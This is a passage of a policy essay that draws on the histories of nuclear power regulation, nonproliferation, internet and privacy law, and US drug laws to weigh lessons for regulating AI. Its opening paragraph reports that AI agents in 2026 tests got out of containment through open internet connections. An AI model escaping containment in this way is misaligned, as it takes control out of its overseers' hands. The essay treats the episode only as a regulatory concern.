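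Containment is also less reliable for AI. A weakened strain of *E. coli* soon dies outside the laboratory, but a copied model runs on any suitable computer. During the tests of 2026, AI agents got out through ordinary internet connections that their developers had left open. Developers can close those connections, but they have no model that, like the weakened bacterium, fails outside the lab.

AI shares the problem of defining what to regulate. The EU's compute threshold is based on how a developer makes a model, much as the 1990 laws were based on how a breeder makes a plant, and it could go out of date in the same way. But EU lawmakers let the Commission revise the threshold without a new statute, which they never did for the definition of a genetically modified organism.

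## What happened in nuclear power, where promotion came first?

Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research before there was an industry to protect, but in American nuclear power, promotion came first. In 1954 the government wanted reactors more than the electricity companies did, and it made the officials who promoted them responsible for their safety too.

### One commission, two jobs

After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly to make weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history, calls these duties incompatible in many respects. Officials promoted nuclear power mostly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet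 Union would get ahead, even though the country had no urgent need for the electricity. In 1953 one commissioner described a "nuclear power race".

Reactors had binding safety rules from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set radiation limits, and a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a second licence to run it. But the AEC's promotional goals influenced how strictly it applied those rules. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it got started.

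In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1 within 30 miles of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a complex reactor designed to make more fuel than it burns. The AEC's outside experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure it could run safely there. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor, then approved construction by three votes to one. The utilities still had to settle the safety questions before they could get an operating licence, but by then they would have spent heavily on the plant.

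Two of the 103 fuel assemblies in the Fermi 1 reactor melted in 1966. No radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a think-tank history sympathetic to nuclear power.

### A cap on liability

Private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage per reactor, and manufacturers threatened to leave the business unless the government covered more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's liability. Walker reports that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. A 1957 Atomic Energy Commission study estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage, more than 12 times the combined coverage.

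A company that never pays for the worst damage has less reason to prevent it, as Guerreiro and colleagues argue about AI developers. But Anderson used the nuclear industry's need for insurance to get safety reforms that the AEC opposed. The act that provided the insurance also made the experts' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. Congress could similarly demand safety rules from AI companies that want it to override state laws.

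The industry now funds the compensation itself, up to about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress originally meant the scheme to last ten years, but it now runs until the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society.

### Larger reactors and an untested safeguard

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to create a market for reactors, and it did. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Designs soon reached 1,000 megawatts, although operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. The commission's licensing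 and inspection caseload grew about sixfold between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by half.

Larger reactors were harder to make safe. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radiation even if the core melted. But a larger core produces more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers hadn't enlarged the containment to match. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could breach the containment. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to flood the core with water if a pipe broke.

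Nobody had tested emergency cooling at a realistic scale. The AEC had planned a test reactor since the early 1960s, but repeatedly fell behind schedule and diverted safety research money to fast breeders. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran small tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

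The tests showed that engineers couldn't trust the calculations behind the real systems. They didn't prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. According to Walker, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress while it rushed out interim standards.

Critics called the standards vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared their doubts. The AEC's hearings began in early 1972, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim standards, but the hearings badly damaged the AEC's reputation.

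Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving promotion to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Richard Nixon had wanted a new agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo, so safety wasn't the only motive. The split took 20 years, and by then utilities had committed billions of dollars to large reactors.

### After Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The emergency system started, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped.

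The long hearings had been about equipment, but in this accident the operators had made matters worse. Longstreth and colleagues say that the NRC, like the AEC before it, had tried to regulate "power plants not people". A presidential commission also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" among the NRC's senior staff, five years after the AEC was split up.

The NRC paused the issuing of operating licences until February 1980. It strengthened operator training and emergency planning, stationed two inspectors at every plant and opened an office to study operating data. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

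Some of this enforcement was poorly aimed. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that constant new orders and reports distracted them from running reactors safely. A study that utilities commissioned in 1994 found that the official rules protected the public but inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In 1997, Congress's auditors complained instead that the NRC tolerated declining safety at some plants. The next year, a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third.

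In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that scales its response to a problem's importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic, praised it. American reactors went from running just over 60% of the time in the 1980s to more than 90% in the early 2000s. Better management by the utilities explains much of the improvement, but strict oversight didn't prevent it.

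### How much did late rules cost?

According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, builders needed 40 to 60 months for the American reactors they finished in the 1960s. A decade or so later, similar reactors routinely took them 150 to 200 months. Inflation-adjusted construction costs, excluding interest, rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for some plants. Costs rose most steeply for plants already under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took 13.

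Rules introduced during construction are expensive because builders may have to redo finished work while paying interest on money they have already spent. Suppose a reactor costs $5 billion before interest, and the company borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly over the construction period. The total is about $6 billion if construction takes five years but almost $9 billion if it takes 13, even if the new rules don't add to the original $5 billion.

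Researchers disagree about how much of the increase came from regulation. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected data on 349 reactors in several countries. One of them wrote a summary for the Breakthrough Institute, *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, which says that the dramatic escalation was purely American. French costs rose more modestly, and South Korea's fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that these figures leave out interest and that the team chose its data selectively, ignoring problems with the French numbers. Leaving out interest matters because it hides much of the cost of delay, as the example shows.

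A study of 50 years of American data found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, even though experience should have made them cheaper. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that changes in safety rules explained only some of the extra cost. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Regulation may also have added to these expenses, since some of the supervisors were probably there to check and document work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

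Another MIT team also put more blame on project design and construction management. In McMahon's *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the West*, one of its members puts costs at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, but above $8,000 in the West. Outsiders have been unable to verify most of the Asian figures.

The timing also suggests that regulation was not the only cause. Costs were climbing before 1979, and utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and interest rates were high. By 1984, OTA, a congressional office, called nuclear power an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". The late rules probably made half-built plants much less economical, but they don't explain why companies had stopped planning new ones.

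### A design and a rulebook that stuck

Early promotion also influenced which reactors people built. Most are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to lead, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors took over although many considered them inferior to their rivals. The US Navy chose them for submarines and paid for much of their early development, so they had a large head start when utilities began to buy. Each order then brought more experience, which attracted further orders.

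Cowan's case is stronger on how light water reactors came to dominate than on whether a better design lost, because nobody knows how well the rivals would have performed with the same investment. Still, a compact reactor that suits a submarine is not obviously the best one to put near a city, and utilities had ordered dozens of large plants before engineers understood the cooling problem in them.

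The NRC then wrote its rules around light-water reactors. One witness told Congress in 2016 that applying them to newer designs was like judging electric cars by the specifications for catalytic converters. A law that took effect in early 2019 required the NRC to create a licensing route for any type of reactor, and the NRC finished it in March 2026.

In May 2025 President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ordered it to revise all its rules. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page licensing overhaul (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It also wants to drop the principle that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the maximum doses unchanged. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, links the changes to Trump's goal of quadrupling nuclear energy production, partly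 to supply AI data centres. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is removing ambiguity and not lowering its safety standards.

The first major reactor rule to result from Trump's order seems sensible. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies may now support an application with data from government demonstration reactors. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety.

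Other changes are riskier. Under a 2024 law, the NRC rewrote its mission statement to include "enabling" nuclear power, which brings back a little of the AEC's double role. Trump has also fired an NRC commissioner. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing too, but they warn that sweeping changes could slow the agency down and make nuclear power lose the public trust it has regained.

### Controlling the bomb

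The United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons less than a year after Hiroshima. In June 1946 its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to bomb-fuel plants. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its own veto. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

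This was a failed attempt at early control, not a decision to wait. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any plan with inspections. Even so, the failure ended the chance to set rules while only one country had nuclear weapons.

President Dwight Eisenhower then promoted nuclear technology abroad, offering in December 1953 to share it for peaceful uses. The United States was soon exporting research reactors and training foreign scientists. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to spread nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it for weapons, a mix of duties similar to the AEC's. At first its inspectors could visit only facilities covered by a specific agreement.

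By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they could use peaceful nuclear technology, and the armed countries promised to negotiate disarmament. The treaty recognised only countries that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear powers, which made the results of two decades of weak control permanent. India objected and never signed.

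India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and described the test as a peaceful explosion. International inspectors had no right to check the reactor. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed a group to agree on stricter conditions for sales. They couldn't take back the plutonium India already had or the training its scientists had received.

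Although controls came late, they did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only partly responsible, since military alliances and American pressure also discouraged countries from building weapons. But inspections gave governments some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining the treaty in 1991. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, so in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a protocol that gives them wider access in countries that accept it.

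*Nuclear Energy*, a briefing for Congress, reports that plans to build reactors in countries without nuclear power, including some in the Middle East, have renewed doubts about controls on nuclear exports (Holt 2026). AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, because an inspector can weigh plutonium but can't easily tell how many copies of a model exist.

### Did the rules catch up?

| Test | American reactors | Nuclear weapons |
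|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes, from the 1950s | For treaty members; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Enforced | Much more strictly after 1979 | Regular inspections, but a veto in the UN Security Council can block punishment |
| Less harm | No core meltdown at an American power reactor since 1979 | Far fewer armed countries than Kennedy feared |
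| Bearable cost | For running plants, yes; for many half-built ones, no | Yes for most members |

Reactor safety rules eventually caught up for plants already running, though officials didn't concentrate on the most serious risks until about 2000. For plants under construction in 1979, catching up was too expensive. The harm to society may be even greater than the financial cost, since utilities burned coal in place of some cancelled reactors, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. The weapons rules slowed the spread of the bomb but could not reverse most of it.

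People draw opposite lessons from the civilian record. Walker's history supports the view that putting promotion first led to distrust. The AEC hid awkward findings to protect the industry, which made its later assurances hard to believe. That distrust led to long hearings, demands for stricter rules and expensive changes to plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues instead that heavy regulation raised the cost of a technology that was already safe. It notes that, oddly, some supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation added much to its cost, while opponents say it did.

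France does not fit the first view well. Its government promoted reactors at least as hard as America's did, and its safety regulator became independent only in 2006, yet its costs rose less. A single state-owned utility built long series of similar reactors, and opponents had fewer ways to delay them. The American nuclear revival of the 2000s is hard to explain under the second view. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, Congress supported the plans, and the NRC had a larger staff, but cheap shale gas and weak demand ended most of the projects.

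Supporters of the two lessons disagree less about the 1960s than they admit. If the AEC had tested emergency cooling properly before it approved dozens of large reactors, it could have shown that the systems worked or told manufacturers to change them while the reactors were still being designed. Requiring those tests first would have delayed some orders by a few years, but it would have spared utilities some of the later delays and given the public a better reason to trust the AEC.

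## What happened on the internet, where rules were put off?

American reactors had binding safety rules from the start, though officials applied them gently. In the 1990s, the US government decided to write few special rules for the commercial internet and let companies police themselves. Europe, Britain and Australia have since imposed duties on the companies that grew in those years, with mixed results.

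### The choice to wait

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's alleged libel, reasoning that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened its message boards. A service that ignored its boards would have been safer in court. Congress thought this incentive was perverse and passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Under that section, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it can remove some posts without becoming responsible for the rest.

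In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred his claim, even though he had told AOL about the posts. He could still sue the person who wrote them, but nobody knew who that was.

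In an early attempt to protect children, the same act made it a crime to send minors indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997, but the companies' legal protection remained.

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. It held that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. On privacy, it favoured self-regulation but warned that pressure for government action would grow if companies did too little. The framework set no deadline and no measure of failure, so this warning did not commit the government to act at any particular point.

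Evidence of failure came within three years. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only 20% of a random sample of commercial websites at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy standards, and it asked Congress for a law. The commission's next chairman dropped the request in 2001. Officials had said in advance what would worry them, but nothing required anyone to act when it happened.

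In October 1998, Congress also temporarily banned taxes on internet access to protect a young industry from thousands of local tax offices. Thierer cites this ban as a model for AI. By the time it became permanent in 2016, nearly nine in ten American adults were online.

### Two exceptions

The spending bill that contained the tax ban also contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The act requires a website to get a parent's consent before it collects data from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children or knows the user's age. Congress also passed a copyright law that month under which a host can lose its protection from liability if it leaves pirated work online after the owner complains. A film studio could therefore make AOL remove a copied clip, but Zeran couldn't make it remove false posts about him.

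Both exceptions show that Congress could write binding rules for the internet in 1998 when it wanted to. Film and record companies were well organised and could put a price on their losses. The children's law had a weakness, because a site that doesn't know a user's age often has no duty under it. Most social networks set a minimum age of 13 and accepted whatever age users gave.

### Did the light touch build the industry?

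American companies came to dominate search, social media and online shopping. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that permissive law on liability, copyright and privacy was a main reason, and some evidence suggests that investors respond to such law. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled that a cable company could store television recordings for its customers without breaching copyright. Using the trend in Europe as a comparison, the economist Josh Lerner estimated that investors then put $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion more into American cloud computing companies over two and a half years than they otherwise would have. By contrast, venture funding for technology firms fell after Europe passed its privacy law, especially for firms that relied on data, according to *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of studies on the law.

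It is much harder to show that deferral explains American dominance as a whole. Amazon, Yahoo and Netscape existed before Section 230. American founders also had the deep capital markets and open immigration that Bradford thinks Europe lacked, and a huge market with one main language. In 2000 the EU gave hosts similar protection from liability, provided they removed illegal content once they knew about it, but no European company grew to rival Google. China held platforms responsible for their users' posts and still produced Tencent and Alibaba, in a large market that foreign rivals struggled to enter.

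Section 230 probably mattered most to sites made of other people's posts, such as YouTube, Reddit and Wikipedia, which could hardly have checked every contribution before publishing it. That benefit came from a permanent liability rule, so it is weak evidence of whether postponing privacy law helped anyone.

### Europe's privacy law

European governments had regulated personal data under a data protection directive since 1995, but penalties were small and enforcement was weak. In February 1999, their regulators warned about software that tracked people without their knowledge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016, gave the rules force when it began to apply in May 2018, 19 years after the warning.

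Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. People can see and delete what companies hold about them, and a company must report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

EU regulators have issued more than €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. The British regulator, which enforces nearly the same law, has issued only £65 million. Ireland accounts for €4.04 billion of the EU total, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*, because many American companies have their European headquarters there and a company answers mainly to the regulator where it is based. Fines can take years to collect. TikTok is appealing against the largest of 2025, a €530 million penalty for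 sending Europeans' data to China.

Tracking is the easiest result to measure. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries and counted connections to outside companies that follow people from site to site. The sites made 50.5% fewer such connections on average when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than in the eight countries outside the EU. Comparing the same sites at the same time avoids many of the problems of comparing one year with another. Several of the other countries also require consent but rarely enforce it, so the wording of the law probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

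Most people click "accept" on cookie banners, which undoes much of the protection. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) counted the advertising and tracking domains that sites with these banners contacted before and after a visitor accepted everything.

| Visitor's location | Before any click | After "accept all" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9.3 | 33.9 |
| Ohio | 48.5 | 56.2 |

Prasad and colleagues cite research in which 72% of users accepted everything. If 72% of users in both France and Ohio did the same and the rest clicked nothing, the average would be about 27 domains in France (0.72 × 33.9 + 0.28 × 9.3) and 54 in Ohio. This is a rough estimate because different sites show banners in the two places, but it suggests that the law removes about half of the tracking even though most people accept it.

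Early research was less encouraging. Johnson reports that websites cut back on outside vendors only briefly when the GDPR took effect. The gap researchers measured in 2026 may reflect later enforcement, including a ruling by the EU's top court that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

Americans got little of this. Yu and colleagues found that California, where companies may track people until they object, and Australia had the most tracking of the ten places. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law, 26 years after the Federal Trade Commission asked for one. A bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but went no further, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. About 20 states now have general privacy laws, starting with California's, which took effect in 2020.

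### What the privacy law cost

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues give the most alarming estimate of the GDPR's harm in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Until autumn 2017, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. In the quarter when the law took effect, 600,000 left, and about a third of all available apps disappeared in less than a year. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

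Users probably lost little when existing apps left, since those apps had only about 3% of total usage. Janßen and colleagues worry more about apps that nobody launched. In their data, roughly 50 of every 1,000 new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a 47% fall in launches would remove failures and leave nearly all 50 successes. If they had no idea, about 26 would remain. The number of apps that reached this level fell by 40%, which would leave 30, so developers seem to have had very little idea which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would lose 32% of the value they get from apps in the long run.

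Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself while clearing out clones, outdated software and apps without privacy policies. On one day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the law applied, 116,654 apps disappeared, and another half a million had gone by the end of April. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have quit on the same day. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, stayed level that spring.

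The comparison between countries fits Oxford's explanation as well as the original one. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues think the law had a worldwide effect, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

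Google's purge can't be the only cause. Its deadlines for updating apps to newer versions of Android fell in August and November 2018, too late to have caused the spring exits. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so the true shares may be higher.

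The GDPR therefore probably discouraged many new apps, but the estimated loss of 32% is too uncertain to rely on. The estimate attributes the whole fall in launches to the law and leaves out any privacy gains that users didn't notice or value when they chose an app. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as location or contacts, were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that didn't (29.7% against 15.6%), so part of the loss was data collection that the law was meant to reduce. Among new apps, weighted by use, the share asking for such information fell from 57% to 47%, although it had already been falling.

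Websites also had losses, but these are hard to separate from gaps in the records. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found a 12% fall in recorded page views and revenue from EU users across 1,084 online firms. Some of that fall is missing data, since visitors who refuse consent can disappear from a site's statistics. A better-supported complaint, which Johnson's review also reports, is that the law hurt small companies more than large ones and left fewer, larger companies selling data services.

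The EU is now revising the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the definition of personal data but changes the cookie rules and makes it easier to train AI. They must still reach a deal with the European Parliament. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports fears that the changes could weaken protection.

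### Children, feeds and age checks

Rules on what social media does to children came later still. In 2021 a former Facebook employee leaked internal research. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Outsiders had been debating such harms for years without the company's data. In 2023 the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. There was still little agreement after two decades of widespread use, partly because no law made companies share what they knew.

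The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to minors, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, to the social network X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers.

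The cases about children are moving slowly. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless feed breaks the law by pushing people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the finding "categorically false". The Commission made a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook in July, and NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns both, could face a fine in the billions if it doesn't change key features. Because these findings are preliminary, they don't yet require either company to do anything.

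Britain passed its first law on age checks for online pornography in 2017, postponed the start repeatedly and dropped the scheme in 2019. Its much broader Online Safety Act of 2023 has required platforms to tackle illegal content since March 2025 and to protect children from pornography and material that encourages self-harm since July 2025. By the end of 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, had fined a pornography company £1 million and the message board 4chan £20,000, which 4chan refused to pay. Pornhub said in October 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77% since the age checks began. Some of those visitors were only hiding their location with a virtual private network, and others may have moved to sites that ignored the law, so children's exposure surely fell by less than that.

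Australia went further and set a minimum age. Since December 10, 2025, major social networks have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The companies shut 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, which shows the law can quickly change what companies do. But a child can open a new account or move to another app, and a year is too short to judge the effect on mental health.

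### Juries in place of regulators

American families and states went to court instead. To get around Section 230, they blamed the apps' design, such as endless feeds and notifications, rather than the posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) covers both verdicts. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. The judge denied the companies a new trial in June, and they have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

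A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial in July, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

The states had more success. In August, days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Clausen and Fernandez (2026) report in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* that Meta will pay up to $16.8 billion, according to court records. That is about one month of Meta's revenue and roughly twice the total GDPR fines European regulators have issued since 2018.

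So liability can punish a company more heavily than a regulator does, but it is a poor substitute for regulation in other respects. The settlement binds only Meta, so TikTok and YouTube can keep features that Meta has to change. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes that the settlement also ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify. The public may therefore have lost evidence that a full trial would have brought out.

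Some critics think the cases go too far. Even Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which calls Meta "a terrible company", warns supporters to consider what they are cheering for. One objection to the legal theory is that an endless feed of dull videos would hook nobody, so a claim about design is partly a claim about content. If courts treat any feature that makes posts appealing as a potential defect, small forums could lose much of their Section 230 protection.

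### Harm by harm

Each delay in the table runs from a prominent public warning to the first broad duty with serious penalties. Other starting dates are defensible and would change some of the delays.

| Harm | Warning | Binding duty | Years | Has the rule caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking without consent, EU | 1999 | 2018 | 19 | Partly: about half as much tracking, at a disputed cost |
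| Tracking without consent, US | 2000 | State laws only | 26 so far | No |
| Children's access to pornography, Britain | 2017 | 2025 | 8 | Partly: less traffic to a major site, but easy evasion |
| Compulsive design, EU | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | Not yet: preliminary findings |
| Under-16s on social media, Australia | 2021 | 2025 | 4 | Too early: accounts closed, effect on health unknown |
| Lies posted by anonymous users, US | 1997 | None on hosts | 29 so far | No |

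Congress has since forced hosts to deal with a few kinds of post, though Zeran would still lose his case today. In 2018 Congress removed part of the legal shield for sites that help sex traffickers. Since May 2026 platforms have had 48 hours to take down intimate images published without the consent of the person shown.

The GDPR's partial success also shows how an established business can influence a late rule. By 2018 publishers relied on income from targeted advertising, and advertisers had built their systems on tracking. The EU required companies to ask permission rather than banning the practice, and companies designed banners that make refusing a nuisance. Regulators have spent much of the time since then disputing the design of the banners' buttons with them.

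## How often do late rules catch up, and what decides it?

Europe's privacy law came 19 years after the first warning about tracking and has only partly caught up. We can compare it with other late rules, on medicines, cars, leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. The warning dates in the table are judgement calls, since someone had usually worried earlier.

| Technology | First credible warning | First binding rule | What prompted it | Result |
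|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested medicines, US | 1933 | 1938 | More than 100 deaths from one medicine | Companies must show a drug is safe before selling it |
| Unproven medicines, US | 1959 | 1962 | Thalidomide births abroad | Companies must also show that a drug works; fewer new drugs |
| Car design, US | 1942 | 1966 law, standards from 1968 | A bestselling book and a spying scandal | Deaths per mile down by about three-quarters |
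| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | 1973 | A new agency, a new exhaust device and a lawsuit | 98% fall in the share of young children with high blood lead |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978 in the US, 1987 treaty | A calculation, then a hole in the ozone layer | Production almost over; recovery will take decades |

### Two drug laws

In the early 1930s the FDA put together an exhibit of products that were dangerous or useless but legal under the 1906 drug law. The exhibit included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, according to *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history. Even so, a bill to replace the old law sat in Congress for five years.

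In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Nobody had tested it for safety, and no law required a test. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the death toll at 105. FDA inspectors could seize the medicine only because the label called it an elixir, which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that legislators had settled most of their arguments before the deaths, so the disaster won votes for a nearly finished bill.

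The 1962 law had a similar history. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the sedative thalidomide to birth defects. According to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, some 10,000 affected children had been born by the time most countries withdrew the drug.

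*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes an earlier warning, a letter in which a doctor, Leslie Florence, reported numbness and cramps in patients who had taken thalidomide for months. Such reports helped Frances Kelsey justify keeping the drug off the American market. But the company that wanted to sell it could still hand out "experimental" pills with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, and that ten babies were born with deformities.

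The 1962 law put drug trials under FDA control and required patients' consent. It also made companies prove that a drug works. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, and came from Kefauver's reform effort. FDA's *Part III* says the law as a whole derived largely from his hearings. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have reached the American market even under the new law. They may be right, but the ten American cases came from experimental pills, which the law brought under control.

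### Cars, petrol and the ozone layer

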